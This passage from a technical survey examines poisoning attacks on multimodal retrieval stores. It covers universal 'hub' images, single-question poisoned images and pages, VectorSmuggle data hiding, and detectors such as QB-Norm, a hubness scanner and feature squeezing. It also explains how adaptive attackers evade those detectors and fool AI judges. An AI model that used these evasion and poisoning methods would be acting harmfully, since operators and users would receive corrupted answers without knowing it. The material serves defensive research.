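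Researchers have studied where adversarial images fall in CLIP's embedding space. *CLIPure* (2025) plotted 30 samples and found clean and adversarial embeddings in distinct regions, though the plot used t-SNE and has the weaknesses described earlier. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) found that the embeddings drift further as the allowed pixel change grows. A detector based on where that drift is expected to end did reasonably well, but it assumes that all attacks push images the same way. Both studies concern attacks on image classification, where the attacker has no reason to aim for a particular query.

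In stores that add a pair's image and text embeddings, the length of the sum is still informative before the system scales it to 1. That length is $\sqrt{2+2c}$, where $c$ is the similarity between image and text, so a pair with $c = 0.30$ gives 1.61 and a pair with $c = 0.15$ gives 1.52. Checking the length therefore tests whether the image and caption agree, but a similar check barely slowed the clean-label attack.

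### VectorSmuggle: tampering with the vectors themselves

Some tests of embedding filters assume a different attacker, who edits vectors after the encoder has produced them. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) studied an insider who hides stolen data in a company's text embeddings so that an accomplice can later read it from a backup. The main test used 68 passages of invented company documents and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072 numbers per passage. Wanger trained two standard detectors, an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), on 27 clean vectors. The SVM learns a boundary around the clean examples. Wanger then used both detectors to compare the other 41 vectors with altered copies.

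| Change to the vector | Cosine with the original | AUROC, isolation forest | AUROC, one-class SVM | Detection rate, isolation forest, at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | 1.000 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0% |
| Scaling by 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.404 | 0.289 | 2.4% |
| Noise, 0.005 per number | 0.964 | 0.638 | 0.796 | 9.8% |
| Noise, 0.01 per number | 0.874 | 0.864 | 1.000 | 39.0% |
| Noise, 0.05 per number | 0.336 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
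| Fixed offset | 0.527 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |

With 41 clean vectors, one false alarm gives a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, so the last column in effect shows what the detector caught with no false alarms.

The detectors easily caught large amounts of noise and fixed offsets. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* reported that they reliably caught scaling too, but the preprint's figures show the opposite. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detectors tended to score scaled vectors as less anomalous than clean ones. Shrinking a vector pulls its numbers towards zero, which probably moved it closer to the middle of the training data.

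A direct length check should have done better. If noise of size $\sigma$ is added to each of the $d$ numbers in a vector of length 1, the new length is about $\sqrt{1+d\sigma^2}$, and the cosine with the original is about 1 divided by the new length. For $\sigma = 0.005$ and $d = 3072$, this gives a length of 1.04 and a cosine of 0.964, which matches the table. The clean vectors therefore seem to have had length 1, so flagging any other length would have caught the noisy and scaled copies. An insider could defeat the check by rescaling each vector to length 1 after altering it.

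Noise also went unnoticed on one of four other embedding models, nomic-embed-text, where the cosine with the original stayed at 1.000. The same noise lowered the cosine to 0.964 on a model with the same number of dimensions. By the same formula, nomic's vectors were probably at least eight times as long as that model's, so the noise was relatively small. A length threshold therefore has to be set for the model in use.

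Rotation preserves a vector's length and the angles between vectors that rotate together. Detection of small rotations stayed at chance level on all five models and on two larger text collections, one with 16,763 passages. Larger rotations can hide more data but were easier to detect. The SVM's AUROC was about 0.9 with 256 hidden bytes per vector and 1.000 with 512 bytes. Clean embeddings fill only part of the space, and a big enough rotation moves a vector out of that part.

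Wanger then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detectors, in a separate test with 128-dimensional vectors. The SVM detected random noise of total length 0.5 with an AUROC of 1.000. When the attacker used the SVM's scoring formula to choose a change within the same limit, the AUROC fell to 0.000, meaning that the SVM scored every altered vector as more normal than the clean ones. The isolation forest's AUROC also fell to 0.000, although the attacker had not targeted it. The altered vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals.

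That last number suggests that the attacker mainly changed the vectors' length. A change of 0.5 at right angles to a vector of length 1 would lower the cosine to 0.894, as the random noise did. If the attacker used the whole allowance, almost all of it must have gone into changing the length, most likely by shrinking the vectors to about half. Normalising the vectors would undo most of that, and a length check would catch it. Wanger didn't test an attacker who had to keep the length at 1, or check whether the evasive vectors could still carry hidden data.

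### An attacker who only controls pixels

Unlike Wanger's insider, someone who uploads a poisoned image cannot rotate or rescale a vector, because the operator's encoder computes it from the picture. They have to find pixels whose embedding lands in the right place. The detection figures for edited vectors don't transfer to that case, because a fixed offset creates a pattern that an encoder would hardly ever produce, while a poisoned image's embedding is a real output of the model.

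This also limits Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin. It cryptographically signs each embedding, together with a hash of the source, when the encoder produces it, so any later edit breaks the signature. If the attacker alters the source before that step, the encoder embeds the altered version and the signature is valid. Wanger states this limit and points to records of where a document came from as the remedy. The usual threat models for poisoned images let the attacker add entries but not change stored ones, so every poisoned image would pass.

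Limiting attackers to small pixel changes doesn't make detectors safe. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) tested a CLIP-based detector on separating two sets of small photographs. The detector's AUROC was 94.68% on unaltered images. Changing each pixel value by at most 1 step in 255 to manipulate the detector's score cut the AUROC to under 10%, so the detector usually rated the altered outliers as more familiar than the in-distribution images.

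Vector length would matter most in an image store that ranks by raw dot product, since an attacker there would benefit from long vectors, as on Contriever. Pixels can be adjusted more finely than words, which should make long vectors easier to find. But CLIP's vision transformers cap the length of any image's vector, because they rescale the features to a standard size just before the projection $W$. How much an attacker could gain would depend on how far below that cap the vectors of ordinary photographs fall, which no one seems to have measured.

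## Images made to match many queries, and counting how often they are retrieved

An operator can run many queries against the store and count how often each image is retrieved. Unlike vector length and density, which describe an embedding by itself, this count measures the image's effect on search results. This test suits images built to match every query, because such an image works only if it is retrieved often.

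### The k-occurrence count

For a set of probe queries $Q$, the k-occurrence of an image $x$ is the number of probes that have $x$ among their $k$ closest images:

$$N_k(x) = \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\big[x \in \text{top}_k(q)\big]$$

Each probe retrieves $k$ images, so the counts of all $n$ images add up to $k|Q|$ and average $k|Q|/n$. With 10,000 probes, $k = 10$ and 100,000 images, the mean count is 1. An image retrieved by 85% of the probes has a count of 8,500.

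If the places went to images at random, only about one such store in 90 would contain any image with a count of 10 or more. Real counts are far more uneven. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few items become neighbours of many others, while many items are rarely neighbours of any. Researchers call this hubness, and it occurs even without an attacker. An operator therefore has to separate the attacker's hubs from natural ones.

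### Why the middle of the queries is a good place to be

Suppose the query embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ all have length 1, and let $m$ be their average. The average similarity between two queries is about $\lVert m \rVert^2$. A vector of length 1 that points along $m$ does better:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \cdot \frac{m}{\lVert m \rVert} = \lVert m \rVert$$

Since $\lVert m \rVert$ is less than 1, it is larger than $\lVert m \rVert^2$. If the average similarity between two queries is 0.22, the unit vector in the direction of $m$ has an average similarity of about 0.47 to all the queries.

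*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) measured similarities in ImageBind, an encoder that places images, text and audio in one space. The average similarity between two captions was 0.219, and between the centre of the captions and each caption it was 0.454, close to the predicted value. Photographs had an average similarity of only 0.311 to their correct captions, so an image near the centre can beat the right photograph for most captions. The attackers' image had an average similarity of 0.392 to the captions.

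*Can You Trust The Vectors In Your Vector Database?* reports that the region around the centre of stored embeddings is nearly empty in practice, so a new vector placed there has few others nearby to compete with for retrieval. Malicious vectors near the centre appeared in up to 99.85% of top-10 results.

### One image against 25,000 captions

Zhang and colleagues altered an ordinary photograph, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, to move its embedding towards the average embedding of 100 randomly chosen captions. They added the altered photograph to a store of 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, a standard set of captioned pictures, and searched the store with all 25,000 of its captions. They repeated this with 100 such photographs, adding one at a time.

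| Encoder | Correct photo ranks first, clean store | Correct photo ranks first, hub added | Hub ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% |

With ImageBind, the average attacker-made hub ranked first for 21,136 captions, and the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. The test has 25,000 captions and 5,000 photographs, so a photograph ranks first for 5 captions on average. The natural hub had about 20 times that average, and the attacker's hub had more than 4,000 times. Almost any threshold between the two counts would separate them.

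A single hub does the most damage when the system reads only one result. In a list of ten, it takes only one place, so the correct photograph was still in the top ten for 79.8% of captions after the attack, compared with 81.0% before. But the hub was also in the top ten for 99.0% of captions, so a model reading ten results would nearly always receive it.

The attacker needs to know the encoder or a closely related one. Zhang and colleagues also built hubs on three models and tested them on a fourth. The hubs ranked first for about 77% of captions when one of the three closely resembled the fourth, and for 0.2% or less when none did. It also helps the attacker to know what kind of questions users ask. A hub built from descriptions of video clips ranked first for 35.8% of the MS COCO captions, compared with 4.8% for one built from text about birds.

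Hubs are less effective in systems that search by image. Zhang and colleagues used 200 bird photographs as the store and 5,724 others as queries. With the OpenCLIP vision transformer, the crafted hub ranked first for only 4.1% of queries, 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. They suggest that images already lie close to one another, so a hub has stronger competition than with text queries.

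The same hub was in the top ten for 90.7% of the bird queries, so a count at $k = 10$ would give a much clearer signal than a count at $k = 1$. The size of the store limits that signal, because an image's count can be at most $n/k$ times the mean. At $k = 10$, this limit is 20 for 200 photographs and 10,000 for the store of 100,000 images above.

The attack also worked, though less well, on an image search example from Pinecone, a vector database company. Without knowing which version of CLIP the system used, the attackers got a hub into the top five results for 31.7% of queries. The universal image that Ha and colleagues used against multimodal RAG is the same kind of hub.

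### Correcting the scores of natural hubs

Zhang and colleagues tested a method called querybank normalisation, or QB-Norm, which developers of search systems use to reduce natural hubness. It keeps a bank of typical queries and records how similar each stored image is to the bank queries closest to it. If the top-ranked image for a new query also ranks highly for queries in the bank, the method replaces its similarity $s(q,x)$ with

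$$\eta(q,x) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, s(q,x)\big)}{\sum_{b} \exp\big(\beta\, s(b,x)\big)}$$

where $b$ runs over the recorded bank queries and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. An image that is close to many bank queries has a large denominator, and its score falls.

QB-Norm worked very well against hubs aimed at all captions. The share of captions for which the hub ranked first fell from 85.1% to 0%, and its median rank fell from 1 to about 700. The correct photograph ranked first for 49.7% of captions, slightly more often than in the clean store without QB-Norm. Like norm clipping, QB-Norm flags nothing and leaves the hub in the store.

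The method takes a lot of computation because the operator has to update the records whenever someone adds an image. If the operator updates them only at intervals, a new hub has no record and keeps its full score until the next update. A variant more than 100 times faster let the hub into the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% for the full method. Neither test included an attacker who tried to get around the correction.

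Zhang and colleagues also tested altering images before embedding them, for instance by JPEG compression, blurring or flipping. These changes lowered the rate at which the correct photograph ranked first by 14.1% on average across the encoders. With ImageBind, a hub built to withstand the changes still ranked first for 24.6% of captions, about 60 times the share of the strongest natural hub.

### Hubs aimed at one subject

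An attacker who wants to influence answers about cars doesn't need to appear in searches for food. Zhang and colleagues built narrower hubs, some of which targeted all captions containing a chosen word. For the others, they divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups of similar meaning and aimed each hub at one group.

| Hub | Correction | Ranks first for target captions | Ranks first for other captions |
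|---|---|---|---|
| One word | None | 28.6% | 0.2% |
| One word | QB-Norm | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| One group of captions | None | 100.0% | 8.6% |
| One group of captions | QB-Norm | 95.3% | 0.1% |

QB-Norm barely protected the targeted captions, probably because few of the bank's queries concern the chosen subject, which keeps the hub's denominator small.

A plain count that used captions as probes should have caught the average hub aimed at a group, even though QB-Norm did not stop it. That hub ranked first for 8.6% of the other captions, or about 2,150, some 20 times as many as the strongest natural hub. The average one-word hub would be harder to catch because it ranked first for only 0.2% of the other captions, or about 50. If the chosen word appeared in 100 captions, the hub would gain another 29 or so, still leaving it below the natural hub's 102. These are averages over many hubs, and some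 of the group hubs may have been much harder to detect.

### A scanner that looks for hubs

*Adversarial Hubness Detector*, formerly HubScan, is an open-source scanner that developers at Cisco and Tel Aviv University described in 2026. By default, it runs 10,000 probes and retrieves the top 20 items for each. Half of the probes are randomly chosen items from the store, and half are the centres of k-means clusters of the stored embeddings. Operators can add real user queries. The scanner gives more weight to a retrieval when the item ranks high or lies very close to the probe.

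It then measures how far each item's rate $h$ is from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of all rates from their own median:

$$z = \frac{h - \text{median}(h)}{\text{MAD}(h)}$$

Some versions of this formula include a constant factor. The formula uses the median because a hub inflates the mean and standard deviation used in an ordinary test. Suppose eleven images have counts of 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 500. The mean is 49 and the standard deviation is 142, so the hub is only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The median is 5 and the MAD is 2, so the hub is 247.5 MADs above the median.

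A second measure shows how widely an item's retrievals spread over different subjects. The scanner sorts the probes into $C$ clusters, finds the share $p_c$ of the item's retrievals that come from each cluster, and computes

$$\text{spread} = -\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

The result is 0 if all retrievals come from one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly across clusters. In the developers' tests, hubs aimed at all queries scored 0.92 and hubs aimed at one subject scored 0.06. The scanner also compares retrieval counts before and after adding noise to the probes, and looks for near-duplicates in case an attacker divides the retrievals among several copies. It adds the scores using fixed weights, giving the retrieval count the largest weight.

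The developers planted ten hubs in each of two stores of about 5,000 images, one of food photographs and one from MS COCO. When the scanner flagged ten items per store, nine were hubs and one was a clean image. When it flagged twenty per store, it found all ten hubs but also flagged ten clean images, a false positive rate of 0.2%. In a store of financial texts with five hubs, the first five items it flagged were the hubs.

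On the food photographs, eight of the ten images flagged by the retrieval count alone were hubs. Adding the spread measure raised this to ten, but the full scanner found only nine, so its extra detectors did not help there. The scanner treats a count that stays stable under noise as suspicious, yet the developers used the same noise test to identify a cruder kind of hub whose count changed by up to 68% when they added noise.

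These detection rates may be optimistic for real images. The developers created their hubs by optimising vectors directly. An attacker who can make only limited changes to an image's pixels has less control over its vector, so the image may be retrieved less often. The developers also didn't try to make their hubs evade the scanner, and they leave attackers who know how it works to future study.

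The choice of probes could matter even more. In a CLIP store searched with typed questions, the attacker's hub has to match text, but the default probes come from the stored images. As with the density tests, the hub could look ordinary among images, so these probes might retrieve it no more often than any other image. Typed questions from the system's own logs would be better probes, although no published experiment seems to compare the two kinds.

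### False alarms from natural hubs

The developers measured false alarms on one million clean text passages from MS MARCO, the set of search questions and passages also used in the TrustRAG tests. Only 0.1% of the passages scored above 5.0, and none scored above 10. The planted hubs in the smaller stores had scored between 13 and 17, so the developers suggest investigating anything above 10. That threshold gave far fewer false alarms than the filters in earlier sections.

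A weakness of the comparison is that the clean scores and the hub scores come from stores of very different sizes. In the small stores, 10,000 probes at $k = 20$ produce a mean count of about 40. In a store of a million passages, the same probes return only 200,000 results, so at least 80% of the passages are never retrieved. The median and the MAD are then both 0, and the formula for $z$ would divide by zero. The scanner must therefore use some other rule, and it is unclear whether a score of 10 means the same thing in both stores. A test that planted hubs among the million passages would settle this.

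No one seems to have published a similar audit of a large image store. Natural hubs are known to be a particular problem when people search images with text, so the false positive rate there could be higher.

Operators can instead flag a fixed number of images, which makes the workload predictable. Flagging the top 0.2% of a store the size of InfoSeek would mean reviewing about 960 images, which takes less than three hours at ten seconds each. The scanner would flag that many images even if nobody had poisoned the store.

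The scanner also performed poorly when the attack covered only one subject. The developers placed ten such hubs in a store with fifteen harmless items that naturally matched many queries. When allowed to flag ten items, the scanner flagged only these harmless items and missed all ten hubs. The AUROC was still 0.995, so about 25 of 5,000 clean items ranked as more suspicious than the average hub. In a store the size of InfoSeek, the same AUROC would put about 2,400 clean images above the average hub.

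Restricting the probes to the target subject recovered all ten hubs. But an operator doesn't know in advance which subject an attacker has chosen, and would have to scan each one. The food photographs fall into 101 categories, so flagging ten images per category could produce up to 1,010 alarms in a store of about 5,000 images.

An attacker could also weaken the signal by adding so many hubs that they compete with each other for places in the search results. If 1,500 of 5,000 items were hubs, 10,000 probes at $k = 20$ would retrieve each hub at most 133 times on average, only about three times the mean for all items. In the developers' tests, the retrieval count had an AUROC of 1.00 when hubs made up 2% of the store or less. At 30%, the AUROC was still at least 0.96 on the two image sets but fell to between 0.62 and 0.80 on three sets of text and code. An attack that large should be obvious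 from the number of uploads.

The developers plan to score items as they arrive, so that a new hub would not remain in place until the next scan. A system could store, for each probe, the similarity of its current $k$-th result. Each new image would then need one comparison per probe, and its count would be the number of probes for which its similarity exceeds the stored value.

### Images aimed at one question

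Let $f$ be the share of queries for which an image is in the top $k$. Its expected count is $f|Q|$, so its ratio to the mean count is

$$\frac{f\,|Q|}{k\,|Q|/n} = \frac{f\,n}{k}$$

In the store of 100,000 images with $k = 10$, an image that comes back for one query in 10,000 has exactly the mean count. Running more probes doesn't make it stand out, because its count and the mean grow in proportion. The genuine photograph that it displaces would have had about the same count. This test is therefore very unlikely to detect an image aimed at a single question, provided that the image stays out of the results for other questions.

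Whether it stays out depends on the attack and the encoder. In *Poison once, fool many*, Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues (2026) introduced Collisio, an attack that aims one image at a question and its paraphrases. They chose one caption as the target, used software to produce variations of it, and moved the image's embedding towards all of them. They then tested the image on captions the attack had not used, which people had written for the same photograph.

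In a test on 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k, the attacker changed each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255. With a CLIP vision transformer, an image optimised only for the original caption ranked first for 89.2% of the unseen captions. Optimising for paraphrases as well raised this to 94.0%. BLIP-2, a newer image-text model, was harder to attack, with a rate of 31.0% for the original caption alone and at best 38.6% with paraphrases. When the system ranked images with a different BLIP-2 score from the one the attacker had optimised, the image rarely ranked first but still reached the top five for more than 70% of the captions.

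Lazzaro and colleagues checked how the poisoned image affected unrelated queries, this time allowing changes of 8 steps. With the CLIP vision transformer, the correct photograph ranked first for 61.1% of the other captions before the attack and 58.3% after it. The poisoned image must have displaced the correct photograph from first place for about 2.8% of them, 28 times an average image's share of first places in a store of 1,000. So on CLIP, an image aimed at one caption can accidentally be retrieved for others often enough to have a noticeable count. With BLIP-2 the loss was 0.1 percentage points, no more than an average image's share.

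They tested JPEG compression of the stored images and encoders trained to resist small pixel changes, but not a retrieval count, a density test or a duplicate filter. With the more resistant of the two encoders they trained this way, the poisoned image ranked first for at most 20% of captions, even with pixel changes of 16 steps. JPEG compression at quality 89 also worked well, but it lowered ordinary retrieval on Flickr30k by about 3 percentage points. They did not test an attacker who prepared for the compression.

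Documents stored as pictures face the same problem. In visual document RAG, the store holds a screenshot of each page, and a vision-language model reads the retrieved screenshots. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) added one altered page to a store of 1,000 pages and tested the attack using 100 questions. When the page targeted a single question and they knew the models in use, it ranked first every time with a large CLIP model. With ColPali and GME, two newer encoders built for document search, it ranked first in 40% to 80% of attempts and nearly always reached the top five.

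The altered page was never retrieved for unrelated questions. Unlike Collisio, this attack also pushed the page's embedding away from questions it was not meant to match. If each question retrieves one page, the poisoned page has a retrieval count of 1, the same as dozens of genuine pages. With only 99 other questions, the test could have missed a few stray retrievals, but a few would not make the page's count stand out either.

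Shereen and colleagues also tried to make one page match every question. On CLIP, the page ranked first for 90% to 98% of held-out questions. On ColPali and GME it never ranked first, and it reached the top five for at most 19%. They link this to the smaller gap between text and image embeddings in the newer models. ColPali also compares each part of a question with its best-matching part of the page. When they replaced that rule with a simple average, the page ranked first for 25% of questions. Without any attack, CLIP ranked the right page first for only 21% of questions, so few operators would choose it for documents.

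None of the tested defences scans the store. Paraphrasing the questions had little effect, except that on ColPali it reduced how often the targeted page ranked first from 60% to 20%. Retrieving five pages instead of one stopped attacks built for one page, but building the attack for five pages restored much of the effect on CLIP.

Two of the three vision-language models that judged the relevance of the pages and answers gave the attacks scores near 0, out of a maximum of 1. When Shereen and colleagues also optimised the page to fool the judge, the scores rose to between 0.79 and 1.00. Pages optimised against one judge did not fool the others, so an operator has some reason to keep the choice of judge private.

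## Image counterparts of perplexity: the MM-PoisonRAG test

An image aimed at one question can have an ordinary retrieval count, an ordinary embedding and no duplicates in the store, so a filter has to look for something wrong with the picture itself. For text, perplexity does this by measuring how surprising the words are. Two rough equivalents for images are the probability that a generative model gives to the pixels and feature squeezing, which measures how much a model's output changes when the picture is slightly simplified. Ha and colleagues tested perplexity and feature squeezing against the four attacks in their MM-PoisonRAG study, and neither separated poisoned cases from clean ones.

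### Why the probability of an image misleads

Some generative models do assign probabilities to pictures. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the values before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Models called normalising flows compute the probability of the whole picture at once, by passing it through a series of reversible transformations. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension:

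$$b(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $D$ is the number of colour values in the image, which is 3,072 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Perplexity over pixel values would be $2^{b(x)}$, the same formula as for text. But a simple image gets a high probability almost regardless of what it shows.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers only 2.39, where a lower figure means a more probable image. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A filter that removed the least probable images would have removed typical CIFAR-10 pictures before typical house numbers. Likewise,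 a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing rated handwritten digits as more probable than clothing.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argue in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that flows fail because they mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in nearly all pictures. Smooth pictures score well because smooth areas are easy to predict.

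This suggests a correction, which Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020) tested in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They losslessly compressed each picture and subtracted the size of the compressed file, in bits per dimension, from the model's score. The difference is the surprise that the picture's complexity doesn't explain. For telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers, this raised the AUROC from below 0.1, an almost reversed ranking, to about 0.95.

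Pixel noise is easier to detect with such a model because noise is hard to predict. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2018) found that images altered to fool a classifier tended to have low probability under PixelCNN, and used this to detect such images. But the natural variation between pictures can hide the noise. If an attacker randomly changes each value of a plain grey picture by up to 4 steps out of 255, each value has 9 possibilities and takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits to encode. An average CIFAR-10 photograph takes more, at 3.46 bits per value, so a threshold low enough to flag the noisy grey picture would also flag most ordinary photographs.

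Generated pictures are harder to detect because they resemble the generative model's training data, so a probability test won't necessarily flag them as unusual. A store may also hold charts, logos and screenshots, which differ far more from each other in complexity than a poisoned photograph differs from a clean one. No published study seems to have run a pixel-probability test on a poisoned image store.

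### How feature squeezing works

Xu, Evans and Qi (2018) designed *Feature Squeezing* to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a model give the wrong label. The filter runs the classifier on the original picture and on simplified versions of it. If the answers differ a lot, the filter flags the picture. With $g(x)$ as the classifier's list of class probabilities and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ as the simplifications, called squeezers, the score is

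$$\text{score}(x) = \max_j \lVert g(x) - g(s_j(x)) \rVert_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, so the score runs from 0 (no change) to 2 (all the probability has moved to other classes).

One squeezer reduces the colour depth. With $i$ bits per colour value, it rounds each value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest of $2^i$ levels:

$$s(x) = \frac{\text{round}\big((2^i - 1)\,x\big)}{2^i - 1}$$

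Reducing the colour depth to 3 bits leaves eight levels, about 36 steps apart on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Rounding to these levels turns 137 and 143 both into 146, which removes a difference of 6, but it turns 125 and 130 into 109 and 146, which widens a difference of 5 to 37. In a picture with many different pixel values, a change of 8 steps pushes roughly 22% of the pixels across a rounding boundary and moves each of those by about 36 steps, so the average shift is still 8. The reduction therefore scatters an attacker's change more than it removes it, and the method relies on that scattering to disrupt the attack.

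Median smoothing blurs an image by replacing each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it, which erases isolated altered pixels. It is less effective against faint noise spread over the whole picture, so Xu and colleagues combined several squeezers. They set the threshold to flag about 5% of clean images. The best combinations caught about 98% of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. The false positive rate on ImageNet was closer to 8%.

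A CLIP encoder produces no class probabilities, but an operator can compare embeddings instead, with $1 - \cos\big(e(x), e(s(x))\big)$ as the score. Clean images would also cause false alarms, since blurring a scanned page or a map can erase the text that determines its embedding.

### The four MM-PoisonRAG attacks

The MM-PoisonRAG study, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, tested two versions of each attack described earlier. Ha and colleagues call attacks on a single question localised and attacks on all questions globalised.

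| Attack | Models the attacker can access | Entries injected | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | None | 1 per question | A generated picture that fits a false caption |
| Localised | Retriever | 1 per question | A similar picture with pixels adjusted to bring it closer to the question |
| Globalised | Retriever | 5 in total | A picture optimised from random noise to match many questions |
| Globalised | Retriever, reranker and answering model | 1 in total | A picture optimised from noise against all three models |

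The localised attacks produced the attacker's answer in up to 56% of cases, and the same poisoned entries worked on four retrievers without re-optimisation. When the attacker had full access, one globalised entry cut the system's accuracy to 0%.

Only three of the four attacks produce optimised pixels that squeezing could detect. Squeezing may miss the globalised image, even though it starts as noise and resembles no photograph, because an attacker who doesn't need the picture to look natural can change it as much as the pixel range allows. Liu, Lai and colleagues, who reran the five-entry version with 500 optimisation steps, point out that it sets no limit on the size of the change. Such large changes may well survive rounding and blurring, which would keep the score low.

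### What the detectors caught

Ha and colleagues first set the threshold at the highest score of any clean case. Every rate was then 0%, for both clean and poisoned cases. This result is weaker than it looks, because a single clean case with an unusually high score can put the threshold above every poisoned case. If a study has equal numbers of clean and poisoned cases whose scores follow the same distribution, there is an even chance that the highest score belongs to a clean case, which makes the detection rate 0%.

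The MM-PoisonRAG test then lowered the threshold to the average clean score. Feature squeezing flagged 44% to 46% of clean cases and 40% to 51% of poisoned ones. A threshold at the average will flag around half of any group whose scores resemble the clean ones, as happened here. Even the highest poisoned rate exceeds the lowest clean rate by only 7 percentage points, and an operator using this threshold would discard nearly half of the clean material.

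A more basic problem with the perplexity test is that it scored the vision-language model's response, not the stored entry. A misled model writes "Buckingham Palace" as fluently as an undisturbed one writes "the White House", so the perplexity of the answer is little help in detecting poisoning. The test also runs after the model has read the poison, so it could at most block an answer, and the operator would still not know which entry to remove.

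A combined detector, with its threshold set to flag 5% of clean cases, gave a fairer comparison. It caught 10.4% and 7.2% of cases under the two localised attacks, and 3.2% and 4.0% under the two globalised ones. Flagging 5% of cases at random would catch 5% of poisoned cases on average. Both globalised rates are below that, so a flag from this detector was no evidence of a globalised attack.

The localised results are only slightly better. All four rates are whole multiples of 1/125, which fits a test on 125 questions with 13, 9, 4 and 5 detections. Random flagging at 5% would catch 13 or more (10.4%) about 1% of the time, and 9 or more (7.2%) about 17% of the time. The 10.4% rate is therefore probably a real signal, while the 7.2% rate could easily be luck. Even if it is real, the signal is of little use, because a flag only doubles the odds of an attack and attacked queries are rare.

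Checking whether each image agreed with its caption caught 0%, since the localised attacks use pictures that fit their false captions.

### Why these rates are upper limits

Ha and colleagues' attacks were built to be retrieved and believed, and nothing in them tries to evade a detector. An attacker who knows about the filter has every option that an unaware attacker has, and more besides. If $D(A)$ is the filter's detection rate against attack method $A$, and $A_0$ is the method of an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, then

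$$\min_A D(A) \le D(A_0)$$

The detection rate measured against $A_0$ is therefore the most that the defender can promise, apart from sampling error. In practice, an attacker might accept a slightly higher risk of detection in exchange for a more effective image, which is another reason to report the attack success rate with the filter running. By the same reasoning, a test against an attacker unaware of the filter gives a lower limit on the attack success rate.

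Many experiments on image classifiers have tested how far detection rates fall against a prepared attacker. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten published detectors they attacked. They wrote each detector's test into the attack's objective, so they searched for a misleading image that would also pass the test. One detector blurred each picture with a 3-by-3 averaging filter, which is close to feature squeezing. They treated the blur as an extra layer of the network and optimised through it. They also found that some detectors that worked on handwritten digits did poorly on colour photographs, which is a reason to doubt that results on small pictures carry over to a large store.

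Feature squeezing itself failed in the same way. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, built images that fooled the classifier both before and after squeezing, with little visible distortion. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran existing attacks at higher strength, without targeting the filter, and the resulting images got past the combined detector on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Attacks that barely cross the classifier's decision boundary are fragile, which probably made the defense look stronger in its original evaluation.

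PixelDefend, the probability-based method, also repairs images before classification by making small changes that increase their probability. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected this way to 9% on CIFAR-10.

Defenders responded by testing against adaptive attacks of their own, but those tests were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, although each of the original papers had tried to include an adaptive evaluation. Adaptive attacks are difficult partly because an attack that has to fool a model and a detector at once is often over-optimised for one and fails against the other. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2022) fixed this in *Evading Adversarial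 Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* by making adjustments towards one goal that avoid undoing progress on the other. Against four recent detectors, their attack reduced both the models' accuracy and the detection rate to 0%.

Tramèr (2022) also gave a theoretical reason for scepticism. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that anyone with a detector robust to changes of a given size could build a classifier robust to changes half that size. The construction is far too slow to use, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. Robust classification is well studied and has improved slowly, so a detector that implies an enormous jump is probably not as good as claimed. Eleven of the thirteen published detectors he checked implied such a jump. The proof covers classifiers and doesn't directly apply to retrieval,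 where there are no labels to get right.

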